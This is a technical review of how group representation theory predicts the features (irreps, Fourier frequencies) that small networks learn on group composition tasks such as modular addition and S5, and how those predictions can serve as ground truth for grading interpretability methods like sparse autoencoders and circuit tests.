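# Using features predicted by group representation theory to test interpretability methods

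## Background: group tasks, their representations, and the missing ground truth

Interpretability research studies what information trained neural networks hold, in what form, and by what steps they turn an input into an output. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but they don't specify these steps. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour, billions of them in a large language model) until the outputs are good. Researchers have built several kinds of tool for working out what the trained weights do, but the tools are hard to check. A tool applied to a language model may return ten thousand candidate "features", and nobody has a list of the network's actual features to compare them with.

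For one family of small networks, we may know in advance which features they should learn. These networks learn to combine the elements of a finite group, a mathematical structure of which clock arithmetic is the simplest example. Representation theory, a branch of algebra, predicts these features, which for clock arithmetic are sines and cosines.

### What the tools look for

For each input, each stage of a network computes a list of numbers, its activations, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A feature is a pattern in that space, very often a direction, that corresponds to something. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature more strictly as a geometric structure whose activation predicts the presence of some concept and causally affects how the network handles that concept. The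 causal condition matters because many patterns predict a concept but aren't used by the network.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) searches for features without any labels. It is a second, smaller model that learns to rebuild the activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. In the version that Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, set out, an activation vector x gives a list of coefficients f, and the coefficients give a rebuilt vector x̂:

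f = ReLU(E(x − d) + e),  x̂ = Df + d

Here E and D are learned matrices, d and e are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. The penalty pushes most coefficients to zero, so the reconstruction of each activation uses only a few columns of D. The columns of D are the candidate features.

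To build a probe, a researcher first chooses a property, then trains a simple classifier or regression to predict it from the activations. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey for mathematicians, gives the example of a model that has just processed the words "The keys on the table". Here, a probe for grammatical number is a linear function of the activations that predicts whether the subject is plural.

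A circuit explanation is a claim about which parts of the network compute which steps of its algorithm. Researchers usually test circuit explanations and features by causal intervention. They overwrite some of the activations with zeros, an average or the values from a different input, and measure how the output changes. A component is necessary for a behaviour if overwriting it ruins the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives overwriting everything else.

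### The missing ground truth

Makelov and colleagues point out that nobody can directly score the features an SAE learns, because the true features are unknown. Reconstructing activations from few coefficients is only a proxy for the real goal, as are most of the scores researchers use to compare SAEs.

Scores used in place of ground truth can be badly wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited six of the scores in SAEBench, the standard test suite for SAEs, and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. Both measure how deleting the dictionary entries most closely tied to a concept affects a probe. When Chanin deleted 500 entries at a time, both scores fell as the SAE trained, so they would rank an untrained SAE above a trained one. To also test the scores where the right answer was known, Chanin had to create artificial activations, each the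 sum of a few directions from a known list of 16,384. The features in these activations are known, but no network learned them.

Circuit explanations have a similar problem. The usual test keeps the proposed circuit and replaces the signals in the rest of the network, but this changes the conditions under which the circuit operates. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited known circuits to make pairs of equal size, and showed that the test can give a higher score to the circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour less well. Intervention is still better evidence than correlation, but a good intervention score doesn't guarantee that an explanation is correct.

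Another way to handle the missing ground truth is for people to specify the features themselves. Makelov and colleagues studied a narrow task that the language model GPT-2 Small can do, completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", and built a dictionary of features from attributes they chose, such as which name appears twice. SAEs found interpretable features for the task but gave less control over the model than the hand-specified dictionary did. The comparison is informative, but the researchers acknowledge that it may undervalue a good dictionary that divides up the task differently from the way people do.

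Neither approach provides a network that learned its features by ordinary training and whose features are known independently. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls for a wider suite of networks with known ground-truth explanations on which to validate techniques. Such explanations may not exist for every network, and Barez and colleagues list it as an open question whether explanations of a network's mechanism have an objective ground truth at all. Levine notes that for a behaviour like a chatbot's refusal to answer, there is no single correct way for the network to behave, and he calls algebra "a cleaner laboratory".

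### Groups

A group is a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements into a third. The rule must be associative, meaning (gh)k = g(hk). The set must contain an identity element that changes nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it.

The numbers 0 to 6 form a group under addition modulo 7, which means adding as usual and keeping the remainder after division by 7, so 3 + 5 = 8 becomes 1. The order of addition doesn't matter, so 5 + 3 also gives 1. The identity is 0, and the inverse of 3 is 4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this group as movement around a clock face with seven hours.

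S5 is the group of all 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. Combining two permutations means carrying out one after the other, and the order matters. Swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same swaps in reverse order.

The group composition task is to predict the product of two elements. For S5, the complete multiplication table has 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries, and a researcher trains the network on some of them and tests it on the rest. The network receives each element as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to show that 4 comes after 3 or that a given permutation is a swap. As *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) points out, multiplying the nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is therefore the same task for a network as adding modulo p − 1, because renaming the symbols turns one table into the other. The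 network can learn only from the structure of the group, which gives a theory of the group some chance of predicting what it learns.

### Representations, irreps and the group Fourier transform

A representation of a group assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: ρ(gh) = ρ(g)ρ(h). (Machine-learning researchers also use "representation" for any internal encoding in a network, but here the word has only its mathematical sense.) A natural representation of addition modulo 7 assigns to each number g a rotation of the plane by g sevenths of a full turn. Rotating by three sevenths and then by five sevenths has the same effect as rotating by one seventh, just as 3 + 5 = 1 modulo 7.

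Some representations split into smaller ones. For example, S5 can be represented by the 5 × 5 matrices that permute the coordinates of a five-dimensional vector. Every permutation leaves the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged, so this representation splits into a one-dimensional representation along that vector and a four-dimensional one. Neither splits further. A representation that cannot be split is called an irreducible representation, or irrep.

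Each finite group has finitely many irreps, and the squares of their dimensions add up to the number of elements in the group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) state this theorem in *A Toy Model of Universality*, and it can be used to check that a list of irreps is complete. The irreps of S5 have dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6, and 1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36 = 120, the number of elements in S5. One of the one-dimensional irreps is the trivial irrep, which assigns 1 to every permutation. The other is the sign, which assigns +1 to a permutation made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number.

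For addition modulo p, the irreps correspond to frequencies. Frequency k assigns to the number g a rotation by kg/p of a full turn, whose matrix entries are cos(2πkg/p) and sin(2πkg/p), up to sign. Over the complex numbers, this representation splits into two one-dimensional pieces with frequencies k and p − k, but a network's weights are real numbers, and over the reals the two pieces form a single irrep. For p = 7, the irreps are therefore the trivial one and those with frequencies k = 1, 2 and 3.

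The group Fourier transform sorts any function on the group by irrep. A function on S5 is simply a list of 120 numbers, one for each permutation, and the weights that connect a neuron to the 120 possible inputs form such a list. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, define the transform of a function x at the irrep ρ as

x̂[ρ] = Σ ρ(g)† x[g], summing over every g in the group,

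where † means transposing the matrix and taking complex conjugates. The result is one block of numbers per irrep, and an irrep of dimension n gives an n × n block. The blocks for S5 hold 120 numbers in all, so nothing is lost. For addition modulo p the formula becomes the ordinary discrete Fourier transform, which writes a list of numbers as a mixture of waves.

The space of all functions on the group divides into orthogonal subspaces, one per irrep. The four-dimensional irrep of S5 described above corresponds to a 16-dimensional subspace of the 120-dimensional space, and a frequency in modular addition to the plane spanned by its cosine and sine. A predicted feature is therefore a subspace that one can write down before training.

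### Adding 3 and 5 modulo 7 with cosines

To see why frequencies would be of any use for arithmetic, take a = 3 and b = 5, and give each possible answer c the score

S(c) = cos(2π(a+b−c)/7) + cos(4π(a+b−c)/7) + cos(6π(a+b−c)/7).

The terms belong to k = 1, 2 and 3. The correct answer is c = 1, where a + b − c equals 7, so every angle is a whole number of turns and each cosine is 1.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Score |
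|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |

Every wrong answer scores −1/2. The cosines for frequencies 0 to 6 add up to zero whenever a + b − c is not a multiple of 7. Frequency 0 contributes 1, and frequencies 4, 5 and 6 have the same cosines as frequencies 3, 2 and 1, so the sum over k = 1, 2 and 3 is −1/2.

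Any one frequency would pick out the right answer, since its cosine reaches 1 only at c = 1. But the margin would be small, because with k = 1 alone the neighbouring answers 0 and 2 score 0.62. Adding frequencies widens the margin, since the waves reinforce each other at the correct answer and cancel elsewhere. A network can therefore solve the task with a few of the many frequencies, which makes it hard to predict which ones it will use.

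The score contains a + b, and a network that adds this way has to build the cosine of the sum out of quantities that depend on a and b separately. Schoolbook trigonometry does it. Writing w for 2πk/7,

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

For k = 1, the number 3 has cosine −0.901 and sine 0.434, and the number 5 has cosine −0.223 and sine −0.975. The first identity gives 0.201 + 0.423 = 0.624, which is the cosine of one seventh of a turn, as it should be for an answer of 1. One more identity brings in the candidate answer:

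cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found that a small network trained on addition modulo 113 uses these identities. For other groups, the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b) replace the sines and cosines, and the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(abc⁻¹) replaces the cosine, because it is largest when abc⁻¹ is the identity, that is, when c = ab. This method provably gives correct answers, but researchers have disagreed about whether networks trained on S5 use it.

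### The network and its late jump

In the standard network for the task, an embedding turns each of the two input symbols into a learned vector. A hidden layer forms weighted sums of the two vectors and passes each sum through a nonlinear function such as ReLU. An output layer computes one score per group element, and the network's answer is the element with the highest score. In the main experiment of Chughtai and colleagues, each embedding had 256 dimensions and the hidden layer had 128 neurons.

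The trigonometric recipe fits this layout well. The embedding can store cos(wa) and sin(wa), and the output weights can store cos(wc) and sin(wc). The hidden layer must compute products of the inputs' sines and cosines, which requires a nonlinearity. Marchetti and colleagues prove that no linear map can solve the task. If the nonlinearity is squaring, two neurons can compute a product, since (u+v)² − (u−v)² = 4uv. ReLU has no exact equivalent, but Nanda and colleagues found that most neurons in their ReLU network were close to quadratic functions of the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

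Networks trained on group tasks often fit their training examples long before they generalise. Power and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network used in language models) on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got almost all of the training examples right within 1,000 steps, but it barely generalised to the other half until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect accuracy there only after nearly a million. They called this delayed generalisation grokking. The thousandfold delay was an extreme case from a run without weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking the weights. Weight decay sped up generalisation in their other experiments. Because the table is finite, a researcher can test every held-out entry, so the jump in accuracy can't come from testing on an unrepresentative sample.

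Grokking also occurs outside group tasks. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced grokking on images and text and eliminated it on arithmetic. They attribute it to a mismatch in how training error and test error depend on the size of the weights.

During grokking, a network with perfect training accuracy may only have memorised its examples, so the predicted features may not be what produces its answers. Nanda and colleagues found that the general mechanism builds up gradually before test accuracy jumps, and that weight decay then removes the memorised part. It is therefore safer to look for the predicted features after the jump.

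Even then, the features may not appear in textbook form. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a tiny language model of 11,856 parameters on arithmetic with moduli up to 10. Whether a run generalised depended on the share of the table in the training set and on the weight decay, and in 49 of 300 paired runs it depended on the number of processor threads. Where the model did generalise, its outputs were periodic, but its embeddings of the digits did not lie on the expected circle. The model had already trained on web text and had only 16 dimensions, so it is weak evidence about the simpler networks that theorems describe. But it shows that a network can solve the task without the embeddings that the worked example suggests.

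Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained on the same group with different random seeds learn different irreps, and Levine observes that researchers still find out which ones only after training. Group theory gives a complete list of candidate irreps, and more recent theorems give some information, under particular assumptions, about which candidates a network will learn and in what order. If researchers can derive in advance which features a network must learn, can they grade interpretability methods against those features?

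## What the theorems predict and what they assume

Researchers have derived the features of group networks from a symmetry of the function the network computes, from the network's optimal weights, and from the course of training. All three derivations lead to irreps, but they rest on different assumptions, and each leaves some properties of any particular trained network undetermined. These gaps matter because researchers can grade an interpretability method only against features that a theorem determines.

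### Networks that ignore shifts of their input

*Harmonics of Learning* (Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that are invariant to a group. The input is a signal over the group, meaning one number for each element, and the output stays the same when a group element shifts the whole signal. For addition modulo 7, the signal is seven numbers arranged in a circle, and a shift rotates them.

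A single neuron shows why invariance leads to frequencies. Suppose it has complex weights w(0), …, w(6) and outputs the squared magnitude of the weighted sum of the signal. Rotating the signal by an hour has the same effect as rotating the weights by an hour the other way. If the output never changes, the rotated weights compute the same function as the original ones. For this kind of neuron, that happens only if the two sets of weights differ by a complex factor u of magnitude 1, so w(g+1) = u·w(g) for every g. Seven steps return to the starting weight, so u⁷ = 1, and multiplying by u rotates by a whole number of sevenths of a turn. The weights are therefore w(g) = w(0)uᵍ, which is a single frequency.

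In the general theorem, matrices replace the numbers. Each unit of the network has a matrix W(g) for every group element g, and these matrices satisfy W(g) = W′ρ(g)†, where ρ is an irrep and W′ is a fixed matrix, so the weights are an irrep up to a fixed linear map. The main assumption, which generalises the step about u, is that two settings of the weights that compute the same function and have the same length in each unit differ only by a unitary matrix in each unit (the matrix counterpart of a complex number of size 1). The researchers prove that this holds for several kinds of network, including single neurons with common activation functions and, under further conditions, the first layer of a deep network. If the weights are also orthogonal, every irrep appears and the weights form the complete group Fourier transform, again up to fixed matrices.

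They also trained networks to be invariant without specifying the group, then rebuilt the group's multiplication table from the weights. This worked for three small groups, one of them non-commutative (the order in which elements are multiplied matters), and it usually still worked with moderate noise in the training data.

The theorem doesn't determine which irrep a unit will have, since the argument holds for any u with u⁷ = 1. It also requires complex weights, whereas ordinary networks have real ones. The researchers leave open whether it extends to attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different inputs.

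A more basic difficulty is that a group composition network isn't invariant in this sense, because changing one of its inputs changes the correct answer. It has only a joint symmetry, in which changing both inputs together can preserve the answer, as when 3 + 5 becomes 4 + 4 modulo 7. The theorem also assumes that the symmetry holds for every possible signal, but a composition network receives only pairs of group elements. So the theorem makes it unsurprising that irreps appear in composition networks, but doesn't prove that they must.

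### Networks with the largest margin

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) asked in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* which weights would be best for the composition task. The margin for one pair of inputs is the score of the correct answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. The network's margin is the smallest margin over all pairs in the multiplication table.

Their network has one hidden layer and a quadratic activation. A neuron with weights u, v and w adds (u(a) + v(b))²·w(c) to the score of answer c. Doubling all the weights multiplies every score by 8, so margins are comparable only between networks whose weights have the same overall size. The researchers measure this size with the L₂,₃ norm, which is calculated by cubing the ordinary length of each neuron's full list of weights, adding the cubes and taking the cube root.

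For addition modulo an odd prime p, they prove that if the network has at least 4(p−1) neurons and the data include the whole table, any network with the largest possible margin has neurons of the form

u(a) = λcos(2πζa/p + θᵤ),  v(b) = λcos(2πζb/p + θᵥ),  w(c) = λcos(2πζc/p + θ_w)

with θᵤ + θᵥ = θ_w. Each neuron has one frequency ζ, and every frequency from 1 to (p−1)/2 appears in at least one neuron. For p = 113, that means at least 448 neurons and all 56 frequencies.

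The proof first replaces the worst case with an average over all input pairs and all wrong answers. Unlike the worst case, the average splits into a sum over neurons, so one can look for the best single neuron. Its contribution is proportional to Σ û(j)v̂(j)ŵ(−j), summed over the nonzero frequencies j. Each term is a product of three amplitudes, and the neuron's total length is fixed. Dividing the squared length equally between two frequencies gives only 2 × (1/2)^(3/2) ≈ 0.71 of what a single frequency gives, so the best neurons concentrate on one frequency.

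The proof then combines such neurons so that every input pair has the same margin and all wrong answers tie. This makes the average margin equal to the worst-case margin, and no network of the same size can do better. All frequencies must appear for the wrong answers to tie. In the worked example modulo 7, the three frequencies together gave every wrong answer a score of −1/2, and leaving out any one would make these scores unequal.

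This argument is needed because irreps aren't the only way to solve the task. A quadratic network can get every sum right with weights spread over many frequencies, but its margin is smaller.

Their theorem for other groups assumes that all irreps are real, that the network has at least 2Σd³ neurons, where d runs over the dimensions of the nontrivial irreps, and that the irreps' traces satisfy a condition. For each class of group elements other than the identity (in S5, permutations of the same type), the sum of d^1.5 times the trace over the nontrivial irreps must be negative. For a single swap in S5, the sign irrep contributes −1, the two four-dimensional irreps contribute +16 and −16, the two five-dimensional irreps cancel, and the six-dimensional irrep contributes 0, so the total is −1. The condition holds for the groups of permutations of up to five objects. Where it fails, each neuron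 in a network with the largest margin still has a single irrep, but some irreps may be missing from the network.

For S5, 2Σd³ comes to 1,190 neurons. The main experiment of Chughtai and colleagues used a hidden layer of 128 neurons and a different activation function, and either difference alone means the theorem doesn't apply.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the result for modular addition from two numbers to k. The activation becomes a kth power, the norm becomes L₂,ₖ₊₁, and 2^(2k−2)(p−1) neurons are sufficient. As before, each neuron has one frequency and all frequencies appear. They trained a network with exactly the sufficient width, 2,944 neurons, to add four numbers modulo 47, using half of the possible sums as training data. Almost every neuron had a single frequency, and the neurons were spread nearly evenly over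 the 23 frequencies.

The margin theorems don't establish that training reaches the largest margin. An earlier theorem shows that as a penalty on the weights shrinks towards zero, the margin of the weights that minimise the penalised loss approaches the maximum. But that theorem is about the global minimum, and gradient descent might stop elsewhere. When Morwani and colleagues trained quadratic networks with the L₂,₃ penalty, the margin did approach the predicted maximum. Yet the modulo-113 network of Nanda and colleagues, trained with ordinary weight decay, used only a few frequencies. A researcher who took "all frequencies appear" as the ground truth for that network would mark a correct method as wrong.

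### Training that starts near zero

The margin argument concerns only the end point of training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) analyses how training gets there, for two-layer networks whose weights start very close to zero. The error of such networks tends to fall in sudden drops separated by long flat stretches.

The researchers divide the neurons into active neurons and dormant ones, whose weights are still too small to affect the output noticeably. During a flat stretch, each dormant neuron turns towards the direction in which its output would best match the remaining error. They call the quality of this match the neuron's utility. The neuron that accumulates utility fastest eventually grows very quickly and becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together until they reduce the error as far as they can, and the cycle repeats with the remaining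 error.

To apply this to modular addition, Kunin and colleagues generalise how the network's inputs are encoded. The usual one-hot encoding represents the number a as a list of p entries, with a 1 in position a and 0 everywhere else. They instead start from any list x, the encoding vector, and represent a by x shifted by a places. One-hot encoding is the case where x has a single 1 and its other entries are 0. Choosing a different x lets a researcher make some frequencies in its Fourier transform stronger than others.

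The theorems show that utility is highest for a neuron tuned to the strongest frequency in x, and that once a group of at least six neurons has learned this frequency, the remaining problem is the same one with that frequency removed. The network should therefore learn frequencies in decreasing order of strength. In a test with p = 20, x consisted of frequencies 1, 3 and 5 with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and a network of 18 neurons learned them in that order.

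*Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti et al., 2026) extends the analysis to every finite group and to products of k elements. Its theorems assume a polynomial activation of degree k, squared error, training on all possible sequences, and weights that start vanishingly close to zero. They also assume that a newly active neuron keeps to its irrep while it grows. In the paper's experiments, this was roughly true, and it was closer to true when the initial weights were smaller.

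The theorem that the network learns one irrep at a time applies to the two-step cycle, which is an approximation of gradient descent. Kunin and colleagues prove that the cycle matches the idealised form of gradient descent for one very simple kind of linear network, but leave the general case open.

### The selection rule, worked for S5

The 2026 analysis includes a formula for which irrep comes next. Among the irreps that the network hasn't yet learned, it is the one with the highest value of

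‖x̂[ρ]‖^(k+1) / (C·n)^((k−1)/2)

Here k is the number of elements to be multiplied, and x̂[ρ] is the block of the encoding vector's group Fourier transform for the irrep ρ. The double bars denote the operator norm, the largest factor by which a matrix stretches any vector. n is the dimension of ρ, and C is 1 if the irrep is real and 2 if it comes with a separate complex conjugate.

The numerator is larger for irreps that are strong in the encoding. The denominator comes from the fixed length of a neuron, which has k + 1 blocks of weights for each irrep, one per input and one for the output. Relative to a one-dimensional real irrep, utility is multiplied by C·n, but each of the k + 1 blocks must be smaller by a factor √(C·n). The combined factor is (C·n)^(1−(k+1)/2), which accounts for the denominator in the formula.

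With one-hot inputs, x has its single 1 at the identity element, so x̂[ρ] is the identity matrix, with norm 1, for every irrep. The theorems also require the entries of x to average zero, but subtracting the average affects only the trivial irrep. All irreps of S5 are real, so the score is 1/n^((k−1)/2), which is 1/√n for pairs.

| Irrep of S5 | Pairs (k = 2) | k = 3 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign (dimension 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
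| Two of dimension 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Two of dimension 5 | 0.447 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| One of dimension 6 | 0.408 | 0.167 | 0.028 |

Networks should learn the sign irrep first, then the larger irreps in order of dimension. Chughtai and colleagues had hypothesised that networks learn irreps from lower to higher dimension. Marchetti and colleagues suggest that this order was hard to see in experiments because it is weak for pairs. They tested this on the group of six symmetries of a triangle, which has a sign irrep and a two-dimensional one. As predicted, the delay between learning the two grew as the sequence length k went from 2 to 5. They also raised the size of the initial weights as k increased, so sequence length wasn't the only thing that changed.

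The formula can't rank the nontrivial frequencies for addition modulo an odd prime. They all have n = 1 and C = 2, so for pairs each one scores 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. Modulo 113, all 56 frequencies tie. The theorem assumes that no two scores are equal. Marchetti and colleagues point out that this holds for almost every encoding vector, but it fails for the one-hot vector, which nearly everyone uses. In S5, the two irreps of dimension 4 tie, as do the two of dimension 5, so the rule can't explain why trained S5 networks favour one irrep over another of the same dimension.

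### Where a single neuron ends up

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, avoided this problem by following each neuron separately. They kept one-hot inputs and cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among answers. Their network is again quadratic and trains on the whole table. Training first changes the directions of the weights while their lengths stay fixed, then changes only an overall scale for each neuron.

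They prove that, with probability one over the random starting weights, each neuron converges to a single nontrivial irrep (together with its complex conjugate, if that is different). Every surviving block of weights also has rank one, meaning it is a column of numbers times a row of numbers. For a four-dimensional irrep of S5, a block is a 4 × 4 matrix with 16 entries, but a rank-one block has only seven degrees of freedom, so the theorem predicts more than the 16-dimensional subspace in which a neuron's weights lie. It also predicts that the output block is a positive multiple of the product of the two input blocks. In modular addition the blocks are single complex numbers, and this relation becomes the condition θᵤ + θᵥ = θ_w that Morwani and colleagues derived from the margin.

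The proof relies on a quantity called energy, which increases throughout the first stage. The researchers list every kind of point at which the increase could stop. Training can reach some of these points only from a vanishingly small set of starting weights, and others are unstable, so a random start misses them with probability one. At the only kind that remains, the neuron has one irrep and rank-one blocks.

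The theorem uses an approximate loss, which is accurate while the network's outputs are small. He and colleagues prove that training on the real loss stays close to training on the approximate one for any fixed period, if the outputs start small enough. But the conclusion about irreps concerns training that continues indefinitely, so this proof does not extend it to the real loss. Experiments on a non-commutative group of 21 elements did show neurons with a single irrep.

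The largest energy available from an irrep is proportional to 1/√(C·n), the same expression as Marchetti and colleagues' score for pairs. If each neuron reached the irrep with the highest available energy, most would reach low-dimensional ones. In He and colleagues' experiments on the permutations of four objects, higher-dimensional irreps instead ended up with more neurons.

He and colleagues attribute this to the starting weights. A list of 120 random weights, one for each element of S5, has on average 36/120, or 30%, of its squared length in the subspace of the six-dimensional irrep and less than 1% in that of the sign irrep. An irrep with a much larger initial share often wins even if another would have given a higher final energy.

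The same conflict appears in modular addition when the frequencies differ in strength. Suppose a neuron tuned to one frequency shifts a small amplitude ε to another. The shift lowers its utility by an amount proportional to ε² and raises it by at most an amount proportional to ε³, because utility multiplies three amplitudes. Every frequency is therefore a local maximum of utility, and a neuron may converge to a weaker one because it started nearby. This contradicts the claim in Kunin and colleagues' theorem that the strongest frequency is the only local maximum, although their result about the highest maximum still holds. The order in which a network learns irreps may still follow the selection rule, since neurons at lower maxima accumulate utility more slowly, but the rule doesn't reliably predict how many neurons each irrep will have.

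### Which networks the theorems cover

| Result | Conditions | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmonics of Learning* | Complex weights, output invariant to shifts of any signal | Each unit's weights are an irrep, up to a fixed matrix | Which irrep, and whether composition networks qualify |
| Morwani and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Polynomial activation, enough neurons, whole table, a special weight penalty close to zero | One irrep per neuron, and all irreps appear for addition and S5 | Whether training reaches the largest margin |
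| Kunin and colleagues; Marchetti and colleagues | Polynomial activation, whole table, squared error, tiny starting weights | The order of irreps when their scores differ | One-hot modular addition, where all scores tie |
| He and colleagues | Quadratic activation, whole table, small outputs | One irrep per neuron, with rank-one blocks | Which irrep, if the group is non-commutative |

This line of research began with transformers that Power and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues trained on part of the table. None of the theorems above covers these networks. The evidence that they contain the predicted features comes from examining their weights after training.

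ReLU is probably the smallest gap. In the experiments of Morwani and colleagues, neurons in a ReLU network with an ordinary penalty had about 90% of their power in one frequency, compared with almost exactly 100% in the quadratic network. Marchetti and colleagues trained networks with several activations on modular addition, and ReLU networks learned irreps in much the same order as polynomial ones. But networks using tanh (an S-shaped function) on pairs and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) on triples seemed to learn several irreps at once. Near zero, tanh has no squared term and GeLU has no cubic term, so the mechanism in the proof isn't available to them. These exceptions are reassuring because the theory correctly identifies where it should fail.

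The evidence on attention is thinner. Li and colleagues found cosine waves in the attention weights of one-layer transformers trained on sums of several numbers. But each dimension mixed two frequencies, whereas the theorem for two-layer networks predicts one per neuron. A researcher who expected one frequency per dimension in an attention layer would therefore have the wrong ground truth.

Weight decay and partial data matter more, because they make it possible to study grokking. The theorems on training dynamics include no weight penalty. The margin theorems include one, but it is the L₂,₃ norm or its counterpart for longer sums, whereas ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of squared weights. All the theorems about composition also assume that the network trains on the complete table. This leaves no held-out examples, so the theorems don't cover the difference between generalising and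 memorising, or the late jump in test accuracy. Li and colleagues' network for four numbers learned the predicted features from half of the data, which is encouraging, but it had exactly the width and penalty that the margin theorem requires.

### Which irreps will a given seed select?

When their conditions hold, the theorems imply that each neuron has one irrep and that its weights in different layers fit together in a particular way. Researchers have so far found other structure only by examining trained networks. The main example is the set of irreps that a run ends up with, which changes with the random seed. Levine's questions for mathematicians include the general form of this problem, namely which of the many algorithms that fit the training data a network learns.

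For commutative groups, He and colleagues partly explain which irrep each neuron learns. In their setting, the irrep that dominates a neuron at the start almost surely stays dominant, while the others shrink exponentially fast. A researcher who saved the random starting weights could therefore in principle predict every neuron's final frequency before training. Across many neurons, these frequencies are spread uniformly over all the nontrivial ones.

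The uniform spread is also why this doesn't solve the problem for the usual networks. A wide network in He and colleagues' setting ends up with every frequency, whatever its seed. Networks like the one Nanda and colleagues studied keep only a few, and no theorem here determines which ones remain. For non-commutative groups, it hasn't even been proved which irrep a single neuron will learn. He and colleagues explain their experiments by suggesting that the size of the starting blocks makes high-dimensional irreps more likely, but they don't prove this.

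For now, researchers testing an interpretability method have to find which irreps a particular network uses by examining its trained weights, without relying on the method being tested.

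## Turning a prediction into labels and scores for one trained network

To build an answer key for one network, a researcher trains it until it generalises, then takes the group Fourier transform of its weights and activations. The researcher measures how much of each neuron lies in one irrep, lists the irreps the network uses, and checks the list by deleting those irreps from the network. The last step is to decide how to score the interpretability method before running it. The best-known example is the transformer that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113.

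### The key frequencies of one transformer

The transformer has one layer, with 128-dimensional embeddings, four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, with strong weight decay, for 40,000 epochs (passes through the training data). The transformer generalised after about 10,000 epochs.

The search for the network's frequencies started from its embedding. Each of the 128 dimensions holds one number for every input from 0 to 112, and a Fourier transform writes these 113 numbers as a constant plus 56 waves. Summing the squares of a wave's coefficients across all dimensions gives the energy at its frequency. In an untrained embedding, each frequency would have about 2/113, or 1.8%, of the energy. In the trained one, only six frequencies had an appreciable share, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only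 five of them. These five, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, are its key frequencies. Labels read from the embedding alone would have included a sixth frequency that the network hardly uses.

The next step is to label the neurons. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activations on all 12,769 pairs with a quadratic function of the sines and cosines of a single key frequency. For 433 of the 512 neurons, this explained more than 85% of the variance. Replacing the activations of those 433 neurons with the fitted functions raised the loss by only 3%. The other 79 neurons have no clean label, so an answer key should leave them unlabelled instead of assigning each one to the nearest frequency.

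Last, they examined the matrix that turns neuron activations into output scores. Ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, account for almost all of it, leaving a remainder less than 0.55% of its size. Each corresponds to a direction in the 512-dimensional activation space, along which the activations follow cos(w(a+b)) or sin(w(a+b)), with 93% to 98% of the variance explained. These ten activation directions are the most useful labels for testing a method that returns directions.

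The timing of the labels matters too. Nanda and colleagues computed the loss throughout training, once with only the key frequencies kept in the outputs and once with only those frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its training examples and did not use the key frequencies. The general mechanism formed between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, and weight decay had removed the memorised part by about epoch 14,000. Labels from the middle period would describe a network with both mechanisms.

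### Energy in one irrep, for any group

For groups other than addition, Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measures a neuron's energy as follows. First average the neuron's activation over all input pairs that have the same product c, which gives one number φ(c) per group element. The energy in an irrep ρ of dimension d is then

P(ρ) = (d/|G|) · ‖Σ φ(c)ρ(c)‖², summing over every c in the group,

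where |G| is the number of elements and the double bars here mean the square root of the sum of the squared matrix entries. The energies of all the irreps add up to the total, Σ φ(c)².

Large irreps get more energy by chance, as they do in random starting weights. If φ is noise, an irrep of dimension d has on average d²/|G| of the energy. For S5, 30% in the six-dimensional irrep is the chance level, while 30% in the sign irrep is 36 times chance. Sivasankar therefore divides each energy by d² before ranking the irreps.

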